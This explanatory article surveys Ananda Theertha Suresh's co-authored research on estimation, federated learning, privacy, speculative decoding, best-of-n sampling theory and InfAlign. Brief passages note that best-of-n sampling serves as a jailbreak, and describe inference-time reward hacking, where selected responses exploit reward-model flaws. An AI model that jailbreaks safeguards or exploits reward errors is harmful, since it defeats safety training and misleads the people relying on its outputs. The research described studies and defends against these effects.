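# Ananda Theertha Suresh on inference-aware alignment and machine unlearning

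## Suresh's career and work on efficient and private learning

Ananda Theertha Suresh is a research scientist at Google who works on machine learning, information theory and statistics. Most of his papers quantify something, such as how many samples a good estimate needs, how many bits a phone must send, or how far a procedure shifts a probability distribution. Since 2021 he and his co-authors have applied the same tools to problems relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They have analyzed how much best-of-n sampling, a common way of steering a language model, changes the model's output. They have also worked on InfAlign, which trains a model to account for that kind of steering, and on machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen examples.

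Suresh earned a bachelor's degree in engineering physics at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, San Diego. His Google Research profile names Alon Orlitsky as his doctoral adviser, and his Yale FDS speaker page lists him as a staff research scientist in New York. In 2017 the Marconi Society named him a Young Scholar for research on the efficient use of information, data and communication. His ML Anthology page lists 60 publications, only one of which he wrote alone, a 2019 paper on releasing histograms privately. The views on alignment and unlearning discussed below come from co-written papers, so they belong to groups of authors.

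### Why Good–Turing estimation works

Suresh and Orlitsky won the best paper award at the 2015 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), ahead of more than 1,800 other submissions, as Fox (2016) reported in *ECE Student, Professor Win Best Paper Award at NIPS Conference*. Their paper was about Good–Turing estimation, which assigns probabilities to things that a sample contains rarely or not at all, such as word pairs missing from a body of text. For a symbol seen t times in n draws, the estimate is (t + 1)/n multiplied by φ(t + 1)/φ(t), where φ(t) is the number of different symbols seen exactly t times.

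The Good-Turing estimator goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking in the Second World War. Good published it in 1953, but for the next half century researchers could prove little about it. Theorists preferred estimators that minimized worst-case error, but these did badly on real data. Suresh explained the problem to Fox by comparing it to choosing a vehicle. Someone who minimizes the worst travel time over every terrain will buy a tank, which is a poor car for the roads where most people drive. He said "the Good-Turing estimator is like having a Transformer", meaning the toy that changes shape.

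Instead of using worst-case error, Orlitsky and Suresh's *Competitive Distribution Estimation* compares an estimator with a rival that is given the full list of probabilities, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but not which symbol has which. They proved that a simple version of Good–Turing always comes within about 3/n^(1/3) of this rival's error, however many symbols there are, and that a more elaborate version comes within about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also showed that with a large alphabet no estimator could guarantee a gap much below 1/n^(2/3). Ten years later, in *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) gave an estimator that reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that the usual mix of Good–Turing for rare symbols and plain frequencies for common ones cannot reach it.

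### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

The error in those results is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the alignment papers lean on the same quantity. For distributions p and q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives too little probability to things that p makes likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If p is a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, D(p‖q) is 0.51 nats. The order matters, since D(q‖p) is only 0.37.

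A language model fits this framework. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model viewed as a distribution over responses is called a policy, written π(y|x). In alignment, developers start from a reference model, π_ref, which already writes fluently, and try to shift it towards responses that people prefer. Since people cannot grade every response, developers usually use human preferences to train a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores a response to a prompt.

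KL-regularized reinforcement learning puts the pieces together. It looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π‖π_ref),

the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that pursues its score without limit tends to end up exploiting its mistakes. The best policy has a simple form: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1 the better response rises to 73%, at a cost of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%, and the divergence comes close to its ceiling here of 0.69.

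### Federated learning

Much of Suresh's earlier work at Google concerns federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model while the raw data stay on each device. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server averages the updates. An update is a long list of numbers, one per parameter, and a phone may have little bandwidth to send it. In *Distributed Mean Estimation with Limited Communication*, which appeared at ICML in 2017, Suresh, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied how accurately a server can estimate the average of n such lists, each with d entries, when every device sends only a few bits per entry.

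They begin with a crude scheme in which each device finds the largest and smallest entries in its list and randomly rounds every other entry to one of those two, with odds chosen so that the rounded value is right on average. This takes one bit per entry instead of the 32 bits of an ordinary floating-point number. The devices round independently, so their errors partly cancel in the average. Even so, the mean squared error is on the order of d/n times the average squared length of the lists, which can be large because d can be in the millions while n is much smaller.

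Rounding causes large errors when a few entries in a list are much larger than the rest. If a list has one entry of 0.71, one of −0.71 and zeros everywhere else, every zero is rounded to 0.71 or −0.71. To reduce the error, each device treats its list as a vector in d dimensions and rotates it before rounding. The server and all the devices build the same rotation from a shared random seed. The rotation flips the sign of each entry at random and then applies a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones that mixes every entry with every other. This preserves the vector's length but spreads a few large entries over all the coordinates, which narrows the range of values and reduces the rounding error. The server averages the vectors it receives and undoes the rotation. With rotation, the error is of order (log d)/n. For a million entries at one bit each, the paper's upper bounds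 are 500,000/n without rotation and about 30/n with it.

Another method reduces the error to order 1/n. Each device uses about √d rounding levels instead of the crude scheme's two, then compresses the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common levels, which keeps the total at a constant number of bits per entry. Suresh and colleagues proved that no scheme in which devices send their messages independently can do better by more than a constant factor. Adding rotation to this method doesn't reduce the error further, because rotation makes all the levels about equally common and leaves the code little to compress. Rotation is still attractive in practice, despite its weaker bound, because its messages have a fixed length. This lets it work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of what the devices send.

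Phone keyboards use federated learning at scale. In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, Chen, Suresh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on users' phones, then converted it on the server into an n-gram model, essentially a table of short word sequences with their probabilities. They needed the conversion because a keyboard must visibly respond to a key press within about 20 milliseconds. They compared such models with conventionally trained ones on tens of millions of users, in American English and Brazilian Portuguese, and concluded that a production-quality keyboard model can be trained on phones without the users' text leaving them.

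However, a model trained to do well on average over all users can serve some groups poorly. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, trained a Spanish keyboard model to do as well as possible on whichever mixture of regions had the highest loss. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 56.0 to 53.4 for Argentine Spanish, the hardest case, but rose from 44.2 to 52.2 for US Spanish. That increase of 8.0 is large compared with the improvement of 2.6, and the result looks rather like the tank in Suresh's example.

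### Differential privacy and its price

Keeping raw text on the phone does not guarantee privacy, because a trained model or a published word list can still give away what somebody typed. Differential privacy supplies a guarantee. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets S and S′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

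Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit of data, which may be everything a person contributed or a single item. When ε and δ are close to zero, anyone who sees the output learns almost nothing about that unit. An algorithm can only meet the condition by adding randomness, which makes its output less accurate.

*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much information is lost to protect privacy. It describes a system for finding words that people often type but that are missing from the vocabulary of Gboard, Google's keyboard. The system builds words up one character at a time. Once "COV" has turned out to be common, a phone whose user typed "COVID-19" contributes only "COVI", and it disguises even that by sending a random shortlist of candidates that may or may not include the true one. At the paper's settings,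 with 10,000 prefixes, 100 possible next characters and ε = 10 for each report, the formula gives a shortlist of 46 out of a million candidates, with the true one on it about half the time. When the server adds up the lists from half a million users, it can pick out common beginnings but cannot distinguish rare ones from the noise.

The production run involved 15 million users and found words, including "afternoonish" and "dragonborn", that account for 16.8% of the unknown words people typed. The share is low partly because of noise and partly because unknown words are scattered over a very long tail. In trials on rare words that the keyboard already knew, the system recovered less as ε shrank, though the loss was fairly small at ε = 10. At that ε, a better way of choosing which words to report and a second pass raised coverage from 77.1% to 92.1%.

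On its own, ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee, because it allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Pooling the reports anonymously strengthens the guarantee to ε = 0.315 with δ = 10^−10 for the final list, so changing one typed word multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1.37, apart from δ. But this protects only one word, and a person could contribute up to 60 words over 60 days. It also depends on Google either summing the reports cryptographically or discarding the individual ones. Sun and colleagues say that protecting a user's whole contribution and letting outsiders verify the privacy claims remain to be done.

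### Speculative decoding

Suresh's work on efficiency later moved from training models to running them. A large language model generates text slowly because it must run once for every token, and each run depends on the previous token. But the model can score several proposed tokens in little more time than it takes to generate one, because the hardware can score them in parallel. Speculative decoding, which Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias proposed in 2022, uses this difference to generate text faster.

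1. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the algorithm records the distribution p from which it drew each one.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one parallel pass and computes its own distribution q for every position.
3. Going from left to right, the algorithm accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)). At the first rejection it drops the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is proportional to max(q(x) − p(x), 0). If it accepts the entire draft, it draws one more token from q at no extra cost.

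The output follows the large model's distribution exactly. A token x can be produced in two ways. The small model can draft x and the algorithm accept it, which happens with probability p(x) · min(1, q(x)/p(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Or the algorithm can reject the draft and draw x as the replacement, and the leftover distribution gives this a probability of q(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). The two probabilities add up to q(x). For example, suppose the large model chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and the small model has the odds reversed. The algorithm always keeps a drafted B and keeps a drafted A half the time, so it outputs A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as the large model. A poor small model slows generation, because the algorithm rejects more of its drafts, but it cannot make the text worse. In alignment terms, unlike best-of-n sampling, speculative decoding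 does not change the policy.

In *SpecTr*, a paper to which Ziteng Sun and Suresh contributed equally, Sun, Beirami and colleagues (2023) asked whether the acceptance rule could be improved. They recast the question as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here the distribution of drafts must be turned into the large model's distribution, and the cost is 1 whenever the output is not among the drafted tokens. The existing rule is already optimal for one drafted token, so any gain had to come from drafting several alternatives at once.

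Applying the old rule to each alternative would break the guarantee. If the small model always proposes 1 and the large model picks 1 only half the time, two attempts produce a 1 at least three quarters of the time. The best possible rule can be found by solving a linear program, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of drafts. SpecTr therefore uses a shortcut. It accepts each alternative with the lower probability min(1, q(x)/(ρ·p(x))), choosing ρ so that the output still follows the large model's distribution. In the example with two drafts, ρ is about 1.71, so the algorithm accepts each 1 with probability 0.29 and the overall chance of a 1 is again one half. This shortcut provably accepts a draft at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as often as the best possible rule.

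They tested SpecTr in 2023 on Google's PaLM 2 models. With eight drafts of eight tokens each, it generated text 2.13 times as fast as ordinary decoding. The paper's headline figure is a 1.37-fold gain over speculative decoding with one draft of the same length, which was 1.56 times as fast as ordinary decoding. But a single draft of four tokens was 1.67 times as fast, and SpecTr's gain over that is about 1.28-fold. The extra drafts also take more computation, so the method suits cases where hardware would otherwise sit idle.

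*Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025), which Leviathan co-wrote, improves on the standard acceptance rule without needing extra drafts. The standard rule is optimal for a single token but not for a run of tokens, because it tests each token separately and stops at the first failure. In the earlier example of two models that generate A or B, if the small model drafts "AB", the standard rule rejects the A half the time, even though the pair has the same probability, 2/9, under both models and so never needs to be rejected. Block verification carries a running ratio of the two models' probabilities through the whole draft and keeps the longest stretch that passes, so a token that is more probable under the large model can make up for an earlier one that is less probable under it. With two-token drafts in this example, the expected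 number of accepted tokens rises from 10/9 to 11/9.

Sun and colleagues proved that no other exact rule that fits into the standard loop yields more tokens on average over a given number of rounds. Across eight datasets, again with PaLM 2 models and drafts of eight tokens, the average speedup rose modestly from 2.30 to 2.45, or 6.5%, and every dataset gained at least 5%. They recommend the change as the default because it adds almost no computation and no complexity to the code. They left combining it with several drafts, as SpecTr does, for later work.

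Those speedups were measured on a model family from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how fast current systems run. Researchers still discuss the methods. *Performance-Driven Policy Optimization for Speculative Decoding with Adaptive Windowing* (2026) cites both papers, along with several newer ones that use speculative decoding to speed up reinforcement learning, where generating responses takes much of the time.

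## How best-of-n sampling changes a language model

Best-of-n sampling, unlike speculative decoding, deliberately changes a model's output distribution. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The method needs no training, and in experiments it has often matched or beaten reinforcement learning at raising reward for a given KL divergence. Meta used it to produce training data for Llama 2, and attackers use it to jailbreak models, or get them to break their safety rules. Suresh and six co-authors worked out which distribution the winning response follows and how far it is from the reference model in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), first posted in 2024.

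### The distribution of the winning response

Line up all possible responses to a prompt from worst to best, assuming that no two have the same reward. Give each one a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability under the reference model. Drawing a response then amounts to picking a uniformly random point and seeing whose stretch it lands in. Drawing n responses and keeping the best amounts to picking n random points and keeping the one furthest to the right. All n points fall below t with probability tⁿ, so a response y whose stretch runs from a to b wins with probability

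π⁽ⁿ⁾(y|x) = bⁿ − aⁿ.

For example, suppose the best possible response has a probability of 1%. Its stretch runs from 0.99 to 1, and best-of-16 returns it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, so it cannot make a one-in-a-billion response common at any practical n.

### A formula that overstates the drift

From 2020 onwards, several papers gave the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference model as log(n) − (n−1)/n. This is the exact divergence between the rightmost of n random points, which has density n·vⁿ⁻¹, and a single random point:

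∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log(n) − (n−1)/n.

But the output is a response, and all points in the same stretch produce the same response. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is therefore only an upper bound on the true divergence. They compared the integral with the true divergence one stretch at a time. A stretch from a to b contributes (bⁿ − aⁿ) log((bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a)) to the true divergence. It contributes the same amount to the integral, plus an extra term because the winning point is not uniformly distributed within the stretch. That term is a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so it is never negative, and the integral is always at least as large as the true divergence.

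A fair coin, with heads as the preferred outcome, shows how the formula differs from the true divergence. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n tosses are tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true divergence is 0.46. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.6, but the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is its value when the coin always lands heads.

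The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice. Its error is at most 2n(n−1) times the sum of the squared reference probabilities. That sum is the chance that two independent draws match, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. The formula is nearly exact at moderate n for long, varied answers, which rarely repeat, but it fails for questions with one short answer. If the best response has probability ε, the error grows roughly like log(nε) once n is much larger than 1/ε.

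Papers that used the formula overestimated the divergence best-of-n causes, so the method's actual trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as in their published curves.

### Estimating the true divergence

Nobody can compute the exact divergence for a real model, because that would take a sum over every possible response. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only ε, now the reference model's probability for the response that won. It treats the winner as the best response there is, with a stretch from 1 − ε to 1, and applies the old integral to everything below it:

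d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε].

This estimate never exceeds the old formula and reduces to it when ε is very small. For the coin, it gives 0.50 at n = 4, fairly close to the true 0.46, and 0.69 at n = 100. Because ε varies between runs, the estimate must be averaged over several of them. It can vary widely when the best response is rare, because it then depends heavily on whether that response happened to appear.

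They tested the estimator on Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 9B model, using four prompts from the Alpaca dataset. One set of tests rewarded responses to which the model assigned high probability, and another rewarded short responses. On prompts that leave little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at around n = 20, and the estimator did considerably better. The authors call the four prompts cherry-picked, so the tests show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

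### Win rates and the alternative of a threshold

The win rate of best-of-n against the reference model is also at most n/(n+1). Of n + 1 responses drawn from the reference model, each is equally likely to be the best. If best-of-n chooses from n of them and the last is the reference model's response, best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1) when there are no ties. Ties can only lower the win rate. In the coin example at n = 4, best-of-n shows heads 15/16 of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, heads scores 0.75 against a fresh toss, because it wins half the time and ties half the time, and tails scores 0.25. The win rate is therefore about 0.72 rather than 0.80, and it cannot exceed 0.75 for any n.

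Another way to use a reward model is to keep drawing responses until one meets a fixed threshold. If a share w of the reference model's responses meet the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average, the KL divergence is exactly log(1/w), and the win rate is 1 − w/2. A win rate of 0.80 requires w = 0.4, which gives a KL divergence of 0.92 nats and takes 2.5 draws on average. When repeats are rare, best-of-4 reaches the same win rate with a divergence of only 0.64 nats, but it always takes four draws. Best-of-n therefore changes the model less, while the threshold method needs fewer draws on average. Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion and leave open how best to balance reward, KL divergence and computation.

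The threshold method does have a convenient unbiased estimator of its divergence. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the expected value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is exactly log(1/w).

### Two conjectures

Beirami and colleagues conjectured that their estimator, averaged over runs, never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with this, but they had no proof, and nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

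Their other conjecture concerns the trade-off curve. When repeats are rare, best-of-n achieves a win rate of τ at a divergence of

log(τ/(1−τ)) + 1/τ − 2.

They conjectured that best-of-n never beats this curve, whatever the reference model. No published paper appears to have settled this either, but a small example refutes it as stated. Suppose the worst response has probability 0.3 and seven better ones have probability 0.1 each. With n = 2, the rule bⁿ − aⁿ gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19, from worst to best. The divergence is 0.175 nats and the win rate is 0.661, whereas the curve's value at that divergence is only 0.658. The curve is therefore not an upper bound, though it may still be a good approximation, since the excess is tiny.

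### Why best-of-n comes close to the optimum

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, again including Suresh, try to explain in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) why a method as crude as best-of-n competes with reinforcement learning. They set a limit on the KL divergence and ask which policy has the highest expected reward within it. The answer is the exponential tilt described earlier, with a factor exp(α·r) whose α is just large enough to reach the limit. They also prove that if a policy within the limit has an expected reward at most e below the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most α·e nats. Any method that achieves nearly the best reward possible within the limit must therefore produce nearly the same distribution as the optimal policy.

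To show that best-of-N qualifies, they make the strong assumptions that the model draws each of the m tokens in a response independently from one fixed distribution p, and that the reward of a response is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. Only the proportions of the different tokens then matter. By Sanov's theorem, the reference model produces a response with proportions φ with probability of roughly exp(−m·D(φ‖p)). Among N = exp(mδ) responses, proportions less than δ nats from p will almost certainly appear, and proportions further away almost certainly won't. Choosing the response with the highest reward therefore means choosing the best proportions within δ nats of p, which is the problem that KL-constrained reinforcement learning solves with a budget of δ per token.

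By the theorem, the divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy, divided by the response length m, goes to zero as responses get longer. The total divergence can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. The theorem also requires a very large N. At δ = 0.1, a 100-token response takes about 22,000 samples and a 500-token response takes about 5 × 10²¹. Best-of-16 on a 500-token response corresponds to a δ of only 0.006, so the theorem has little direct bearing on how people use the method. The paper's numerical checks are more encouraging. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the total divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

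Real tokens depend heavily on the ones before them. In a follow-up, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) removed the independence assumption. They let each token depend on a fixed number of previous tokens and proved the same per-token limit with the same N. Their reward must still be a sum, though each term can now depend on two neighbouring contexts. This allows a penalty for repetition but generally not a reward for a correct final answer.

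They also found that, for responses of a single step, the two methods agree exactly only if the reward is the logarithm of a response's rank u between 0 and 1, up to scaling and a constant. Tilting a uniform distribution by such a reward gives the best-of-n density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. An exact match also requires a continuous range of responses. With d equally likely words and rewards of this form, the divergence between the two methods shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

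Evidence from real models supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest possible reward gain for a given KL penalty, without assuming anything about the structure of the text or the reward. The researchers estimated this limit from samples for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to it on both, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short.

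### What happens when the reward is wrong

All of these results take the reward as given. A win rate of 0.80 means that the reward model scores the new response higher 80% of the time, but people may not prefer it that often. The results also hold for a reward that favours harmful text, which Beirami and colleagues say helps explain why best-of-n works so well as a jailbreak.

Flaws in a reward model matter more as n grows, because the selected response tends to have a higher reward score. Suppose that a response's true quality equals its rank under the reward model, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of responses are worthless and score well only by exploiting a flaw. The expected true quality under best-of-n is then n/(n+1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 4, then drops to 0.39 at n = 16 and below 0.01 at n = 100, even though the expected reward score keeps rising.

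Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this pattern inference-time reward hacking in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their main theorem, that true reward as a function of n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the reward model's scale and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.31 at n = 1, 0.35 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. The average does have a single peak if true reward rises once and then falls along the scale. Whenever true reward is falling at the top of the scale, increasing n must eventually lower the average, because the selected response gets closer and closer to the top.

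The harm that reward model errors cause in best-of-N depends on how one measures those errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-N can fall short of the best policy by at least 0.17·√N·ε, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. In the cases it gives, the reward model misjudges a response that has a probability of at least 3/N. Such a response can be rare enough to barely affect the average error, but N draws will include it more than 95% of the time.

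Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, instead give an upper bound on the shortfall based on the reward model's worst error on any response. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows. Another part, proportional to the worst error, does not shrink, but an upper bound does not prove that extra samples hurt.

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ·reward). As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives the reference model. For a fixed λ, the KL divergence between the output distribution and the exponential tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Drawing more samples therefore brings the output closer to a policy with a fixed tilt instead of favoring high rewards ever more strongly.

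Aminian and colleagues found that this smoothing replaces the worst error in their bound with a milder average, but adds a term that shrinks as λ grows. Smoothing gives the better guarantee when the reward model's worst mistakes are much larger than its typical ones. They tested it on Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, using another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced this decline.

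Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that searches for the n or λ at which true reward stops rising. It needs a sample of true scores, perhaps from a judge that is impractical to run on every response. If true reward has several turning points, the search can return the wrong one. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they corrupted the reward model's scores for only the top 5% of responses. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

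They also propose drawing a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeping the best. With uniformly distributed rewards, this method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt's at the same expected reward, and it has only one setting to tune. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which they treated as the ground truth. Some of the small models' rewards conflicted with the larger model's from the start, and in those cases it was best not to optimize at all.

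The other route is to improve the reward itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, for the exponential tilt, the loss from a flawed reward grows as its errors get larger and as the KL penalty gets weaker. Under mild assumptions, averaging k reward models shrinks that loss in proportion to 1/√k, though it cannot remove a mistake that all the models share.

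## InfAlign: training a model for how it will be sampled

Alignment training usually tries to make a single response from the model as good as possible. Part of that training is wasted if a developer then runs the model with best-of-n sampling, because best-of-n already discards poor responses and the model gains little by learning to avoid them. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to train a model for the procedure that will select its responses. Suresh is one of the paper's twelve authors.

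A small example shows how much the procedure can matter. A response's rank, from 0 to 1, is the share of the reference model's responses that it beats. Model A matches the reference model except that it never gives a response from the bottom half. Model B gives a response from the top tenth 58% of the time instead of 10%. Both have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference model. The table gives their win rates against the reference model when both sides use the same procedure.

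| | One response | Best of four | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (drops the bottom half) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Model B (favours the top tenth) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models are nearly equal on single responses, but B is much better under best-of-four sampling and A is much better if an adversary keeps the worst of four responses.

### The objective and its solution

Balashankar and colleagues define an inference-time procedure as a map T that turns the model's distribution over responses, π, into another distribution, T_π. The user sees a response sampled from T_π. Exact speculative decoding leaves the distribution unchanged, so T_π = π and training needs no correction. Best-of-n and many other procedures do change it.

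The inference-time win rate, W, is the model's win rate against the reference model when both use the same procedure. InfAlign looks for the policy that maximizes

W(π ≻ π_ref) − β · D(π‖π_ref).

The penalty applies to the model, not to the output of the procedure. Balashankar and colleagues chose this because people will also use the model for other tasks and in other ways, so it should keep its general abilities. If the penalty applied to T_π instead, a change of variables would reduce the problem to ordinary alignment.

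Their central result is that, for any procedure, some transformed reward R makes ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning produce the optimal policy π\*. The proof is short. Set R = β log(π\*/π_ref), and the exponential tilt of the reference model reproduces π\* exactly. But this is no help in finding R, because it requires knowing π\* already. A second theorem gives two equations that R and π\* must satisfy together, provided that the procedure is differentiable:

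π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

R(x, y) = ∂W/∂π(y|x), evaluated at π = π\*.

In the second equation, a response's reward is the rate at which the win rate rises as the model assigns that response more probability. Under best-of-n, a mediocre response gets little reward because it is rarely the best of the n samples.

Each equation depends on the other's solution. One could start with a guess and alternate between them, but every round would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible for a real language model. The paper also has no proof that alternating would reach the optimum.

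### Calibrate, transform, train

The practical method, InfAlign-CTRL (for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning"), avoids those equations in three steps.

1. **Calibrate.** For each training prompt, draw K responses from the reference model and score them with the reward model. The calibrated reward u of any new response is the share of those K responses that it beats, with ties counted as half.
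2. **Transform.** Apply a function Φ chosen to suit the inference-time procedure.
3. **Train.** Run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with Φ(u) as the reward. The paper uses PPO.

Calibration keeps the order of the responses to a prompt but discards the scale of the raw scores, which can mean different things on different prompts. When the researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank varied considerably across prompts.

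If there are no ties, the reference model's calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because exactly 30% of its responses fall in the bottom 30%, and likewise for any other share. This holds for every prompt, reference model and reward model. After training, the ranks have density f(u) proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β). Let F(u) be the share of the trained model's responses that rank below u. The reference model wins under best-of-n when its best response, which has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, outranks all n responses from the trained model. The trained model's win rate is therefore

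1 − n ∫₀¹ F(u)ⁿ uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The KL divergence depends only on f. Researchers can therefore compare transformations by computing a few integrals, without training a language model.

For best-of-4, the paper recommends transforming the calibrated reward with Φ(u) = exp(10u). Moving up one percentile then adds about 55 times as much reward at the 90th percentile as at the median, whereas without the transformation it adds the same amount everywhere. These differences matter more than the ratios between rewards because adding a constant to every reward does not affect training.

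The best possible transformation for best-of-n satisfies

Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ vⁿ⁻¹ dv.

F again depends on Φ, but both are now functions of a single number, so a computer can easily update them in turn. If training changes the model only slightly, F(v) is close to v, and for n = 4 the slope of Φ is proportional to u⁶. Moving up one percentile then raises Φ 34 times as much at the 90th percentile as at the median. The simpler function exp(10u) has a similar shape and does almost as well in the paper's calculations.

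Two other choices of Φ correspond to existing methods. Setting Φ(u) = u gives the objective of IPO, which trains directly on preferences, and setting Φ(u) = log u gives best-of-n distillation, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n with a single response. Both are optimal or nearly optimal for single responses, but neither is optimal for best-of-4 or worst-of-4.

Worst-of-N is best-of-n jailbreaking from the defender's side, where the response with the lowest safety score is the one that counts. The paper handles it with a negative exponential such as Φ(u) = −exp(−10u), which rises from −1 at the bottom to −0.37 at the 10th percentile and −0.007 at the median. Moving a response out of the bottom tenth therefore adds almost two thirds of the available reward, while making a fairly safe response safer adds almost nothing.

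### Experiments with PaLM 2

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google model from 2023. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversation datasets and a set of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model for each task and calibrated it with K = 100 responses per prompt. They used a larger model, PaLM-2 M, to judge the results. The baselines were PPO with the raw reward, IPO, and two best-of-n distillation methods, BonBon and BOND. They trained with several values of β to compare methods at similar KL divergences.

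Compared with the best baseline, InfAlign-CTRL raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization. On harmlessness, it raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%. These are the largest gains along each curve. The transformations that did best in the calculations, exp(10u) and its negative counterpart, also did best in training. Even without a transformation, calibration improved the single-response win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the baselines on summarization.

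A developer does not need to know n exactly. On helpfulness, both exp(5u) and exp(10u) beat all the baselines at n = 2, 4 and 32. Exponential transformations also did better with rewind-and-repeat, which redraws a response up to 32 times, stopping when one reaches the 85th percentile of the reference model's rewards.

The paper also compares the method with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of responses from the model being trained and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Like calibration, this compares a response with others to the same prompt, but it requires new samples throughout training. InfAlign-CTRL did better than GRPO under best-of-4 and about equally well on single responses.

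However, the researchers used a restricted version of GRPO to equalize the number of scored responses. They kept the model that generates the groups fixed, whereas GRPO normally updates it during training. The comparison therefore does not show that InfAlign-CTRL beats standard GRPO.

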